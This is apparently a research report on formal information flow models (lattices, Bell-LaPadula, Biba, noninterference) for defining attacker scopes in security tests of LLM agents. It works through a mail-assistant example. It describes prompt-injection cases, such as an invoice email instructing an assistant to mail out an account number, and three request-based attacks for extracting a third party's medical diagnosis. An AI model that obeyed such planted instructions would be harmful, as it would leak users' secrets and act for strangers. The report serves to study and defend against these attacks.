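# Formal information flow models for defining attacker scopes in LLM agent evaluations

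## Tool-using agents and how security tests describe their attackers

Formal information flow models are mathematical descriptions of which parts of a computer system can influence which other parts. Computer scientists originally developed them for operating systems and programs. One of the best known is noninterference, published by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer in 1982, which roughly requires that changing a given input never affects a given output. Researchers have since applied these models to AI agents, which read text from many sources and act on it. In security testing, the models can be used to specify what an attacker can read and alter. Readers need that information to interpret a result such as an attack succeeding in 12% of runs.

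### The agent loop

A tool-using agent is a large language model plus ordinary software that carries out the actions the model specifies. The model itself only turns text into more text. The software gives it a context, which is all the text it works from at that moment, and a list of tools, such as "search the inbox" or "send a mail". The model outputs a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the arguments to run it with. The software runs the call, appends the result to the context and passes the context back to the model, which outputs either another call or a final answer to the user.

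*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) models this as strict turns, where each action completes and returns an observation before the next one begins. Real systems can be less orderly, and in *AgentTriage*, Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe agent software that revises plans, runs several tools at once and delivers results late. They also distinguish an attempted action from its result, because a call the model has planned may fail or a control may block it.

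For security, the contents of the context matter more than the order of the turns. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), u is the user's message, and d is everything else (retrieved documents, tool outputs, web pages, memory, and messages from other agents). A well-behaved model follows s and u and treats d only as data, but it receives all three as one run of text. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, write this as z = concat(I_T, O_U), where trusted instructions I_T and untrusted observations O_U are joined into a single input z. The developer can describe the boundary between them in words, but that description is also part of the text in z.

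### A mail assistant

A small example makes the later definitions easier to check. Take an assistant that handles one person's mail and has six components:

- the system prompt, which includes the rule "never put account numbers in a mail";
- the user request, which the owner types;
- the tool descriptions, short texts that tell the model what each tool does and which arguments it takes;
- the inbox, where anyone who knows the address can put a message;
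- the memory notes, which the assistant keeps from one session to the next and which hold the owner's bank account number;
- the outgoing mail.

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to answer the plumber. The model searches the inbox and finds a message asking for a free afternoon. It opens the memory notes to check the owner's week, which brings the account number into its context along with the calendar, and then sends a reply. Nothing has gone wrong, but a model that can send mail has had both a stranger's text and the owner's secret in its context.

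The attacker also never has access to the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the runtime monitor (trusted code outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call) or the test code, since someone who can rewrite the test code doesn't need to attack the agent.

Mail assistants are also a well-tested kind of agent. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that LLMail-Inject, a public competition to attack one, produced 208,095 unique attack samples.

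### Prompt injection, confidentiality and integrity

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. In direct injection, the attacker writes the user request. For example, someone who finds the owner's laptop unlocked could type that the rule about account numbers no longer applies and that the number should go to an outside address. In indirect injection, the attacker instead plants the instructions in material that the agent will fetch. For example, a stranger could send an ordinary email about an invoice, with an instruction near the end for any assistant reading it to send the stranger the account number on file. When the owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the model reads that instruction too. If it obeys, the stranger has in effect chosen the next tool call.

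Researchers documented direct prompt injection first. *AgentDrift* (2026) recounts that Greshake and colleagues then showed that the same mechanism works when an application retrieves content the attacker controls. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) defines this indirect form by the attacker's access: the attacker can write to external content such as mail bodies, documents or web pages, but controls neither the user's input nor the system prompt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that participants in one public competition found more than 8,000 successful indirect attacks across 13 models and 41 scenarios.

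An injection can violate two different requirements. Confidentiality requires that secrets not reach anyone who isn't allowed to learn them, so the mail assistant's account number must not reach the stranger. Integrity requires that untrusted sources not influence what must be trusted, so the stranger's mail must not determine whom the assistant writes to. The invoice attack violates both, but either can be violated alone. A planted line that makes the assistant cancel the owner's appointment with the plumber violates integrity without revealing anything. The assistant violates only confidentiality if, without any injection, it adds the account number to its reply to the plumber.

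Alpay and Alpay measured secret leaks and forbidden tool actions separately and found that a defence can reduce one while increasing the other. In their confidentiality test, the context holds a secret belonging to another customer of the same system, and the attack succeeds if the model repeats it. In their tool test, an untrusted tool output names a forbidden action, and the attack succeeds if the model selects that action. With no defence, the model leaked the secret in 3 of 16 runs and chose the forbidden action in 15 of 16. Wrapping the untrusted text in markers that declare it to be data reduced forbidden actions to 11 runs but raised leaks to 9. A filter that removed the other customer's records stopped every leak, but the model chose the forbidden action in all 16 runs. There were too few runs to rank the defences, and both models were small (Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters),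 but the results show that a single averaged score can hide an increase in one kind of failure when the other decreases.

### What an attack success rate counts

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. If a tester plants the invoice mail, runs the mail assistant 200 times and finds that it mailed the account number to the stranger in 24 runs, the rate is 12%. Of the 86 papers on threats to agents that *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) covers, 66 use this rate or an equivalent as their main metric, and only 19 of those also report how well the agent did its ordinary work under the same attack. According to the survey, results may not be comparable even when their metrics have the same name.

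This is partly because "reaching the goal" has several meanings. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on the same 600 tasks with five models. When the models only had to answer in text, a judge model rated them as going along with the attack in 28.0% of cases. When they had working tools in a sandbox, checks on files, mail and databases found actual harm in 4.1%. Both rates are for models with no added protection. When runs under three sets of protective instructions are also counted, 291 of the 347 sandbox harms occurred on tasks where the same model's text answer had passed. The text and sandbox results came from separate runs with different prompts and tools, so this doesn't mean that the judge misread 291 answers, but it does show that neither rate can stand in for the other.

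The attack success rate also depends on the software around the model. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 cases on several agent harnesses, the programs that manage an agent's tools, memory and permissions. Attacks on the model GLM-5.2 succeeded 54.7% of the time on the harness OpenClaw and 12.6% on Nanobot. The number of attempts an attacker gets matters as well, so Damianakis and Psounis report success as a function of it.

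### Four attackers of 2026

The most basic choice, before any of these, is who the attacker is. A fourth benchmark, TaskBound, is planned in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026), a position paper with a threat model that defines five classes of attacker, C1 to C5. Li considers agents on supercomputers, where an agent works under its user's account and reads job logs, shared files and the output of other people's tools. The concern is that poisoned text could divert the agent from its task while it issues only commands that the account is allowed to issue. TaskBound is still a plan, so there are no success rates yet.

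| Benchmark | What the attacker may write | What is off limits | Does the threat model state what the attacker may read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSecBench, Alpay and Alpay | Retrieved content and tool outputs | System prompt, user request, model weights, defence code, scoring code | No, though the formal definitions imply some reading |
| SafeClawBench, Tian and colleagues | User message, documents and web pages, tool results, proposed memory entries | Privileged system prompts, benchmark code | No |
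| HarnessRisk, Bai and colleagues | Content or metadata of files and messages, extensions, configuration inputs, recovery information | Model weights, system prompt, user's objective, test runtime and criteria; direct tool calls; protected state | No |
| TaskBound (planned), Li | C1: scientific files; C2: job logs and similar output; C3: a tool's description or output; C4: shared storage; C5: another agent | Administrator access, model weights; scheduler, cluster control and test harness count as trusted | No |

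The attackers in the second column are hard to compare. In the mail assistant example, the attacker of Alpay and Alpay is a stranger who controls what arrives in the inbox and what the tools return. Tian and colleagues also let the attacker write the user request and gain access to the memory notes. Bai and colleagues keep the user request out of reach but let the attacker supply extensions, which bring their own tool descriptions. The SafeClawBench and HarnessRisk attackers can each write something the other cannot, so neither is strictly stronger, and a lower success rate on one benchmark supports no definite conclusion about the other. Li's classes are numbered, but Li does not present them as a ranking either.

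The last column is emptier than it should be because all four threat models specify what the attacker can write, influence or control, but not what the attacker can read. AgentSecBench comes closest to an exception in its mathematics. Alpay and Alpay define the attacker as a function 𝒜(s, u, π) that chooses the untrusted text based on the system prompt s, the user's request u and the application's policy π, so the attacker in effect knows all three. In the confidentiality test, the function also receives the secret, a random string, and writes it into the other customer's record next to an instruction to reveal it. This detects leaks well, since the string is very unlikely to appear in the answer by accident. But it is an odd model of data theft, because the attacker already knows the secret, and a successful attack reveals it only to the user, whom the threat model treats as benign.

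Whether that matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants an appointment cancelled doesn't need to see anything afterwards, though knowing the system prompt would help in writing the email. An attacker who wants the account number needs a place to read it, so they gain nothing if the assistant shows the number on the owner's screen but succeed if it emails the number to them. A test that searches only the final answer for the secret misjudges or misses these two cases. Tian and colleagues count a protected value in the final answer as evidence of harm. With no added protection, they found it in 5 runs where the attacker had planted text in a document or web page, and in 19 where the attacker had planted it in a tool's result. Their threat model doesn't specify whether such an attacker ever sees the answer.

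Damianakis and Psounis do specify what their attacker sees. The attacker never reads the system prompt, but after each attempt it learns whether the attempt worked and gets a transcript of the user's request, the tool calls, the tool outputs and the visible replies. They call this deliberately permissive, and it seems reasonable for testing whether an agent takes a forbidden action. It would be a poor choice for testing whether the mail assistant keeps the account number secret, because once the assistant has opened its notes, the attacker can read the number in the transcript without any injection.

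Other papers grant the attacker much less, or something of a different kind. The attacker in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) is a user who sees only the model's replies. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), the attacker can inspect the public tool interface and any exposed workspace files, but not private instructions. In *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026), the target is a mail assistant much like the one above, and the attacker knows how mail enters the prompt and watches how the system responds. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) separates what the test's builders know from what they pass on to the program that writes the attacks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) treats observation as a separate axis from injection. All of these papers, like the four benchmarks, give the attacker some way to put text in front of the model, so authors leave out reading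 rights more often than the right to insert text. Authors who do state reading rights tend to mix knowledge of the design, feedback after an attempt, and access to a component's actual contents, which are quite different things.

Three questions follow. The first is whether a formal model can define an attacker's scope (what the attacker may read and what the attacker may alter directly) precisely enough that two testers working from the same definition would build the same attacker. The second is where ranking attackers from weak to strong fails. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) ranks them this way on four axes, including the attacker's goal, but it is hard to see how wanting to change an agent's behaviour makes an attacker stronger or weaker than wanting its secrets. The third is whether prompt injection, which often ends in a leak, is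 fundamentally a failure of secrecy or is better described by theories of integrity.

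## Attacker scopes as permissions and as lattice labels

### A scope as two sets

An attacker scope is a pair of sets (R, W), where R contains the components the attacker may read directly and W contains those the attacker may alter directly. For example, a stranger who can send the mail assistant a message and receives the mail it sends has R = {outgoing mail} and W = {inbox}.

The definition needs the word "directly" to be usable. If the assistant copies the account number from its memory notes into a reply to the stranger, the stranger learns the number, but the memory notes still don't belong in R. They belong to the effective scope, which includes whatever the attacker can reach through the agent's copying and acting. The purpose of the test is to find the effective scope, so a tester who put the notes in R would be assuming the access that the test is supposed to detect.

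A scope (R′, W′) contains another scope (R, W), written (R, W) ≤ (R′, W′), when R ⊆ R′ and W ⊆ W′. An attacker with the larger scope can do everything the other can, since an attacker doesn't have to use every permission. If each scope has a permission the other lacks, the two are incomparable. The mail assistant's six components give 12 permissions, six to read and six to write. An attacker can have or lack each one, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible scopes, though many correspond to no particular attacker. The four benchmarks compared earlier specify what the attacker may write but not what the attacker may read. On a system with six components, such a description fits 2⁶ = 64 different attackers.

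*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes an access matrix for operating systems, with one row for each domain (a context with its own permissions, such as a user's account) and one column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists what that domain may do with that object, for example "read" or "write". An attacker scope is one row of this matrix with only the "read" and "write" permissions kept.

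The removed entries include the rights to change the matrix. In Lampson's system, a domain with "owner" access to a file can give any domain further rights over it, and a "copy flag" on a right lets its holder pass that right on. An attacker with either power could enlarge their scope during a test. A tester who works with (R, W) therefore has to rule out such powers or grant the enlarged scope from the start.

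The matrix has a more serious limit: it controls who can access an object, but not where the contents go afterwards. The assistant's row must include reading the memory notes and writing outgoing mail, because answering the plumber takes both. The stranger's row includes reading the outgoing mail. Each entry is reasonable, but together they let the account number reach the stranger in two permitted steps. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) starts from this gap. It also cites a result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman that no general procedure can decide, for every system modelled by an access matrix, whether a right will ever leak to a given process. Denning wanted to find restrictions that make this question easy to answer.

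### Denning's lattice

Denning's model has five parts. The first three are a set of objects that hold information, a set of processes that move it, and a set of security classes that label the objects. The fourth is a flow relation →, where A → B means that information labelled A may flow into an object labelled B. The fifth is a combining operator ⊕, which gives the label of anything computed from two inputs. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that → does not allow.

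She then argued that any sensible choice of → and ⊕ forms a lattice, which is a partly ordered set of labels in which any two have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The argument goes property by property:

- A → A holds for every label, because copying a value onto itself is harmless.
- If A → B and B → C, then A → C. Otherwise a program could do in two steps (b := a, then c := b) what the policy forbids in one.
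- If A → B and B → A, then A and B are the same label. Information could move freely in both directions, so one of the two is redundant.
- The set of labels is finite, as in any practical system, and has a lowest label that may flow everywhere. Constants are natural candidates for it.
- A → A ⊕ B, since otherwise an input could not flow into its own result. And if A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C, because a program could copy both inputs into objects labelled C and combine them there.

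The last property makes A ⊕ B the least upper bound of A and B, usually called their join. Together, the properties imply that greatest lower bounds also exist. Sandhu's tutorial *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) treats these axioms as the theoretical foundation of lattice-based access control. The most useful consequence for an agent follows from the second property. If every step respects the flow relation, so does every sequence of steps, so trusted code can check one tool call at a time without foreseeing the whole run.

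Denning gave two basic kinds of lattice. One is an ordered series of levels, such as unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret, where the join of two labels is the higher one. The other uses sets as labels, and the join of two labels is their union. In a system with medical, financial and criminal records, an object labelled {medical, financial} may receive information of either kind or both, but no criminal records. A product lattice labels each object with both a level and a set, and compares each part separately.

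Denning also dealt with information that moves without being copied. If b starts at 1 and a program runs "if a = 0 then b := 0", b ends up as 0 exactly when a was 0. Someone who reads b therefore learns something about a, even in runs where the assignment never happens. This is an implicit flow, in which information passes through the program's choice of branch. Denning's rule is that the label of the tested value must be allowed to flow into every object that any branch might write. A compiler can find those branches in a conventional program, but a language model has no such visible structure, so the cautious assumption is that everything in the context influenced every output. Denning's model excludes covert channels, such as a program's effect on system load.

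### Rules for secrecy and rules for trust

The best-known secrecy rules are slightly older than Denning's paper. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) defines security and compromise precisely within a mathematical model of a computer system. In its usual form, the Bell–LaPadula model allows a process to read an object only if the object's secrecy level is no higher than its own, and to write to an object only if that object's level is no lower. Denning restated this as a → p → b, where the process p reads a and writes b. Information passing through the process therefore never moves to a lower secrecy level.

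Bell (1974), the third volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, refined the writing rule, which the series calls the *-property. Each process has a current security level, made up of a classification and a set of categories. The process may read objects at or below that level and append without reading to objects at or above it, but it may both read and write only objects at exactly that level. Bell also exempted trusted subjects from the rule, provided someone has demonstrated that they will not mix information of different levels. A language model is a poor candidate for that exemption, since many attackers try to persuade it to mix information.

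Secrecy rules alone don't protect data from damage, because they let a process with no clearance write into a secret file. Biba (1977), in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, illustrated the problem with a database of interstate transport routes. Its secrecy level has to be low because many ordinary programs use it, but hardly anyone should be able to change it because emergency logistics depends on it. No single level meets both requirements, so Biba gave every object and process a separate integrity level, based on the damage that sabotage could cause. The mail assistant's tool descriptions are similar, because publishing them may do no harm but a false one could redirect every email.

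Biba put the most trusted data at the top of the integrity order, so information flows down that axis but up the secrecy axis. Using one direction for both is easier, so here data may flow from public to secret and from trusted to untrusted. Each component c has a secrecy level s(c), where 0 is public, and a trust level t(c), where 0 is the most trusted and higher numbers mean less trust. Data may flow from component c to component d when s(c) ≤ s(d) and t(c) ≤ t(d).

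Under this convention, Biba's strict integrity policy has the same form as the secrecy rules. A process may read an object only if the object's t is no higher than the process's, and may write to it only if the object's t is no lower. These rules prevent trusted processes from reading untrusted data and untrusted processes from writing to trusted objects.

Biba's low-water-mark policy instead lets a process read anything, but each read sets the process's t to the join of its old value and the object's t. (The name comes from Biba's original ordering, in which the label measures trust and so falls.) The mail assistant would start at t = 0 and could update its memory notes. After opening a stranger's mail, it would have the stranger's t and could no longer write to the notes. Biba proved that, under this policy, no chain of reads and writes can carry information to an object more trusted than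 the one it came from.

Biba also thought that the policy behaves badly in practice. A process can lock itself out of the objects it needs, and the only remedy is to restart it. Reading one newsletter would be enough to do this to a mail assistant. A variant of the policy also lowers the labels of altered objects, but careless processes then gradually bring everything down to the lowest level of trust, and the labels only show the corruption without preventing it. Biba's ring policy restricts direct writing but not reading, so each process is responsible for checking what it reads, and prompt injection is a language model's failure to do so.

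### Three attackers of the mail assistant

These rules limit both what a process reads and what it writes, on both axes, but an attacker doesn't have to obey all of them. An attacker who has learned a secret can publish it outside the system, and won't refuse to read a document because it is untrustworthy. The limits that remain are the secrecy rule for reading and the integrity rule for writing. An attacker is then a point (r, w) in the product of the two orders, with

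R = {c : s(c) ≤ r} and W = {c : t(c) ≥ w}.

The attacker can read everything up to secrecy level r and alter everything no more trusted than w. Raising r lets the attacker read more, and lowering w, which means giving the attacker more trust, lets it alter more.

This example has three attackers. The stranger sends mail to the owner and receives the replies. The supplier provides the tool that sends mail, so it writes the tool descriptions and handles each outgoing message, and it can change those messages. The malicious user has found the owner's laptop unlocked and can type requests into the assistant's window, which also displays the inbox and the sent mail. Anyone, including these three, can put a message in the inbox. The table shows one possible labelling by levels and the attackers who actually have direct access.

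| Component | Secrecy s | Trust t (0 = most trusted) | Who reads it directly | Who alters it directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 3 | 0 | none of the three | none of the three |
| Memory notes | 3 | 0 | none of the three | none of the three |
| User request | 2 | 1 | user | user |
| Tool descriptions | 1 | 2 | supplier | supplier |
| Outgoing mail | 0 | 2 | stranger, supplier, user | supplier |
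| Inbox | 2 | 3 | user | stranger, supplier, user |

The formula gives the correct R and W for both attackers. The stranger is the point (0, 3), with R = {outgoing mail} and W = {inbox}. The supplier is the point (1, 2), with R = {outgoing mail, tool descriptions} and W = {inbox, outgoing mail, tool descriptions}.

The malicious user needs r = 2 to read the inbox and w = 1 to type a request. But the point (2, 1) also includes reading the tool descriptions, rewriting them, and altering outgoing mail in transit, none of which a person at the laptop can do. A tester who followed these labels would build an attacker who rewrites tool descriptions and report the results as the danger from an unlocked laptop. Reordering the levels only moves the error to another attacker. If the tool descriptions and outgoing mail are made more trusted than the user request, the user's W is correct, but the labels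 wrongly allow the supplier to type the owner's requests.

The same labels apply to the assistant's own work. When it answers the plumber, its context combines the system prompt, the request, the tool descriptions, the plumber's mail and the memory notes. The join of their labels is (3, 3), as secret as the notes and as untrusted as the inbox. Outgoing mail has the label (0, 2), so the flow rule forbids the reply on both axes. It would forbid even a sentence the owner had dictated, because the request has secrecy 2. A mail assistant that strictly obeyed these labels could never send mail, so any usable policy needs declassification, a deliberate and permitted release of secret information, and some form of endorsement, which deliberately raises untrusted data to trusted status.

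### Why levels nest and sets need not

Choosing different totally ordered labels would not remove the malicious user's extra permissions, because such labels can express only nested sets on each axis. Take any two attackers with reading levels r₁ and r₂. Since the secrecy labels are totally ordered, we can assume r₁ ≤ r₂. If the first attacker can read a component c, then s(c) ≤ r₁ ≤ r₂, so the second can read it too. Hence R₁ ⊆ R₂. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that one of the two W sets always contains the other.

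Two scopes can still be incomparable, because one attacker may read more while the other alters more. But with six components, increasing r adds components in a fixed order, from none to all six, so there are at most seven different R sets. There are at most seven W sets for the same reason. Any one labelling by levels can therefore express at most 7 × 7 = 49 of the 4,096 scopes.

This problem arises only when the same labels have to describe more than one attacker. For any single pair (R, W), a tester can assign secrecy 0 to the components in R and 1 to the rest, and do the same for W on the trust axis. Relabelling the system for each attacker doesn't solve the problem, because "level 1" would then mean something different in every test. Ranking attackers by nested scopes can therefore go wrong even when each attacker's description is sound.

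Labels that are sets avoid the restriction. With Bell's categories, each component has a set of categories, and a subject may read the component only if the subject's clearance includes all of them. Suppose each component has its own category, so that the inbox has the set {inbox}, and the attacker's clearance is the wanted set R. The attacker can then read c exactly when {c} ⊆ R, meaning that c is in R. Biba's integrity levels have compartments of the same kind, so a clearance of W does the same for writing. Because R and W can be any sets of components, these labels can express every scope, and the same labelling works for all attackers. With six components, there are 64 reading clearances and 64 writing clearances, which together cover all 64 × 64 = 4,096 scopes.

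Labels can also name people instead of components, as in the last two columns of the table. Each component then has a set of readers and a set of writers, and an attacker's R is the set of components whose reader sets include that attacker. Any list of scopes can be written this way, by adding each attacker to the reader sets of the components in their R and to the writer sets of those in their W. These sets also form a lattice. Data may flow to a component if that component has no readers that the source lacks and its writer set includes everyone who could have written the source. Combined data gets the intersection of its sources' reader sets and the union of their writer sets.

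As a list of permissions, this is Lampson's matrix in a new notation, but the lattice adds a rule for combined data. Denning described the gain as separating the right to access information from the right to pass it on, and thought a practical system needs both kinds of control.

*A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) extended reader sets to systems whose users don't trust one another. Each label lists an owner for each source of the data and the readers each owner permits. Only readers whom every owner permits may receive the data. In the paper's example, {o1: r1, r2; o2: r2, r3}, the owners are o1 and o2, and r2 is the only effective reader. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result's label keeps all the owners and, for each owner, only the readers that both original labels allow.

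In the mail assistant, the plumber's message might have the label {plumber: plumber, owner} and the calendar in the memory notes might have {owner: owner}. A reply that draws on both has the label {plumber: plumber, owner; owner: owner}, so only the owner may read it. If the owner adds the plumber to the second part, the reply may be sent to the plumber. This declassification is limited because each party can loosen only their own part of the label, so the owner could not release the plumber's message to the stranger. Myers and Liskov pointed out that a label with a single list of owners and a single list of readers could not enforce this limit, because it wouldn't show which owner had allowed which readers.

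Reader and writer sets without owners are enough to define attackers. Owners are useful when a test must decide whether a release was legitimate, because a release is then a leak if any owner did not permit it.

### Attackers who work together

When two attackers collude, each can tell the other what they read, and each can write what the other asks for. Their joint scope is (R₁ ∪ R₂, W₁ ∪ W₂), the smallest scope that contains both. Colluding with the stranger doesn't enlarge the supplier's scope, which already contains the stranger's. The supplier and the malicious user together can read and alter everything except the system prompt and the memory notes.

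Two attackers who collude can complete an attack that neither could complete alone. Suppose one attacker can put mail in the inbox but never receives a reply, and another can read a backup of the outgoing mail but can't write anything. Alone, the first can make the assistant mail out the account number but can't see it, and the second can only wait for it to appear. Together they can steal it, so finding no theft when each attacker is tested separately doesn't show whether the pair would succeed.

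With labels by level, the pair has the higher of the two attackers' r values and the lower of their w values. With categories, merging the attackers' clearances can overstate what they can read. Suppose a file has the label {medical, financial}, and one attacker has clearance for medical records and the other for financial ones. Neither may read the file, and sharing what they can each read doesn't give them access to it. But their merged clearance would be {medical, financial}, which would admit them. Testers should therefore merge the scopes rather than the clearances. The two methods agree when every component has its own category.

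Merging two attackers' scopes still covers only what they can access directly. Denning wanted secure systems to prevent users from obtaining information by collaborating "in arbitrarily ingenious ways" with others who have access to it, and whether a system does this depends on the pair's effective scope.

### A three-level lattice in a working agent

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, built a secrecy lattice into a personal assistant and measured what it stops. Their attacker is an outsider who asks the agent for someone else's private data. In one scenario, Emily wants her ex-husband Mark's mental health diagnosis, which Jane's agent holds. Emily cannot read the agent's records, system prompt or memory, but she can send messages and create shared pages. In this report's terms, her scope is close to the stranger's, with a shared workspace added to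 both R and W.

The defence, FlowSeal, has three linearly ordered labels: ⊥ for outside destinations, "agent" for the agent's working memory, and ⊤ for private records. Code outside the model intercepts every tool call. When the agent reads a private record, the context's label becomes the join of its current label and the record's, and anything derived from the context inherits that label. The agent may write content to a destination only if the content's label may flow there or if a declassification check approves the release. That check is a separate call to a language model, which receives the protected records and the proposed text, but not the attacker's messages, and answers SAFE or BLOCKED. Writes to destinations that the data's owner has approved skip the check, and the code always refuses writes to blacklisted ones.

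Two levels would apparently be enough, although Shim and colleagues call three necessary and sufficient. Their join rule gives the label ⊤ to a context that has touched a private record, and their proof uses that label too. The middle level, "agent", never changes a decision, because neither it nor ⊤ may flow to ⊥.

They tested FlowSeal with three new attacks that use ordinary requests. In the first, Emily creates a shared page with a blank section for Jane's notes, so that disclosing the diagnosis looks like filling in a form. In the second, she lists true and invented facts about Mark and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. In the third, a message asks the agent to reply only with "completed", while a shared page asks for the details. The second attack is a natural-language version of Denning's implicit flow, because the agent writes nothing secret and Emily learns which facts are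 true from the ones it doesn't delete.

The baseline for FlowSeal was an agent given a carefully written prompt with instructions to act as a state machine and seek consent before sharing. Over 105 scenarios with three runs each, the baseline agent leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items to the shared-page attack, 75.6% to the deletion attack and 43.8% to the split-channel attack. With FlowSeal, the rates were 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%. In a smaller trial on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack extracted 34.7% of the items from an agent with another defence, PrivacyChecker, and no items from an agent with FlowSeal.

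The lattice accounts for only part of these large reductions. When Shim and colleagues replaced the declassification check with one that always blocks, leakage under the shared-page attack stayed low at 1.3%, but the agent completed none of its harmless tasks. With a check that always approves, it completed 79.4% of them and leaked 24.9%. The full system completed 72.4% and leaked 0.5%. The labels ensure that a check runs whatever the attacker has persuaded the agent to believe. A language model still decides which messages are harmless, and the paper's confidentiality theorem explicitly excludes its mistakes.

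FlowSeal also reduced legitimate sharing. In a variant where the data's owner would consent if asked, the agent with FlowSeal disclosed 32.7% of the records it should have, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% with the four prompt-based defences tested alongside it. Shim and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the agent asking for consent less often.

FlowSeal's lattice covers only secrecy. It has no trust axis, so the code treats a stranger's mail and the owner's request the same way. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection and poisoned tools from their threat model because, they argue, an injection could make the agent give out data without invoking the defence. It isn't obvious why that would happen when the code intercepts every write, but they didn't test it. Their results therefore cover an attacker who can make requests, but not one who can take over the agent's instructions.

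### Where fixed labels fall short

The scopes above treat each component as a whole, which is often too coarse. The stranger can add a message to the inbox but can't edit the plumber's message, and can read only the outgoing mail sent to the stranger's address. Bell's distinction between appending and writing captures some of this. Biba pointed out that a mechanism controlling access to whole files can't enforce a policy about parts of files. A tester can split the components, for example by treating mail to or from the stranger as separate from other mail. That raises the number of components from six to eight and the number of scopes from 4,096 to 65,536, and the tester still has to decide how finely to split.

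A single pair (R, W) cannot express time limits, because it makes both permissions permanent. A supplier may be able to change a tool description only until the owner installs the tool, and a visitor may have the laptop for only ten minutes. Testers can use a separate scope for each stage of a run, or let labels change as the run proceeds, as the low-water-mark policy does. Denning warned that changing labels can also leak information. For example, a user can learn something when a file disappears from view because its label has risen.

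Some permissions also depend on what happens during the run. Suppose the assistant shows its memory notes to whoever is at the keyboard, but only after someone has entered the owner's password. The malicious user's R should then include the notes only for runs in which someone enters the password, so neither including them nor leaving them out is right for every run. Splitting the notes into smaller parts doesn't help, because the same line of text can be readable in one run and not in another.

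## Noninterference as the meaning of a scope

Permissions and labels specify which components an attacker can access, but a tester also needs to know what the attacker can achieve with that access. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, criticised the older access control models for not specifying this. These models describe a mechanism for enforcing security without defining security itself, so it is easy to build an obviously insecure system that follows their rules exactly. Noninterference avoids this problem because it is defined only in terms of what people do and see, regardless of the mechanism the system uses.

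### Deleting the attacker's commands

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) describes a system as a machine with users, states and commands. The function do(s, u, c) gives the next state when user u issues command c in state s, and out(s, u) gives what user u sees in state s. A history w is a sequence of pairs (u, c) that records who issued which command.

Let view(w, u) be what u sees after the machine has worked through w from its initial state, and let delete(w, G) be the same history without the commands of a group of users G. Then G does not interfere with another group G′ if, for every history w and every user u in G′,

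view(w, u) = view(delete(w, G), u).

The users in G′ see exactly what they would have seen if nobody in G had ever done anything.

Goguen and Meseguer also define noninterference for a set of commands, which they call an ability. Their example is the ability to create, change or delete a file F. If this ability does not interfere with user u, and F did not exist at the start, then F must always appear to u not to exist, whatever anyone has done to it. The W of an attacker scope is an ability. For the stranger who writes to the mail assistant's owner, W contains only one command, which adds a message to the inbox.

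The R of a scope corresponds to the function out. Goguen and Meseguer assume that out includes everything the system outputs to a user, and leave aside what users learn by other means. A claim of noninterference therefore covers only the observations the tester has put in R. If R omits how long a reply takes, the claim does not cover delays.

The definition also makes the effective scope exact. An attacker can effectively read a component if, for at least one choice of the attacker's inputs, changing the component's contents changes what the attacker sees. An attacker can effectively alter a component if changing the attacker's inputs changes the component's contents.

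Nobody can check every history one by one. Rushby proves a version of a theorem by Goguen and Meseguer that reduces the task to three conditions on single steps:

- Two states that look the same to u give u the same outputs.
- Two states that look the same to u still do so after the same action in both.
- An action by someone who must not interfere with u leaves u's view unchanged.

If all three conditions hold, induction on the length of the history extends the result to every history. The mail assistant fails the second condition. Let u be an observer who sees only the assistant's tool calls. Two inboxes that differ in the stranger's message look the same to u until someone opens them. If the owner then types the same request in both cases, the model reads different text, and its next tool call may differ.

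### Comparing two runs

Testers usually replace a harmless message with a harmful one and compare the results. This gives the two-run form of noninterference, in which any two histories that differ only in the commands of G must look the same to u. For a deterministic system, this form is equivalent to the original definition. Deleting G's commands turns both histories into the same shorter one, so if each looks like the shorter one to u, they look like each other. Conversely, deleting G's commands is one way of changing them, so the two-run form implies the original.

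To apply this to an agent, let a stand for what the attacker puts into the components in W, and s for the secrets, meaning contents that the attacker may neither read nor alter directly. Let T be the outputs that must stay trustworthy, and O everything the attacker observes through R. With the owner's request and all other contents fixed, the two requirements are:

- integrity: T(a, s) = T(a′, s) for all a, a′ and s;
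- confidentiality: O(a, s) = O(a, s′) for all a, s and s′.

The first case is integrity, where the stranger is the attacker and the task is to summarise the morning's mail. T is the list of tool calls that send mail, delete something or change the memory notes, including their arguments. In the first run, the stranger's message is an ordinary invoice. In the second, it is the same invoice with a planted instruction to send the account number. If the assistant sends nothing in the first run but mails the stranger in the second, T has changed, so the stranger has interfered. The summary on the owner's screen also differs, but it isn't part of T because a summary should depend on the mail. Many useful tasks also let a stranger's text affect a tool call, such as when the assistant books the afternoon that the plumber proposed.

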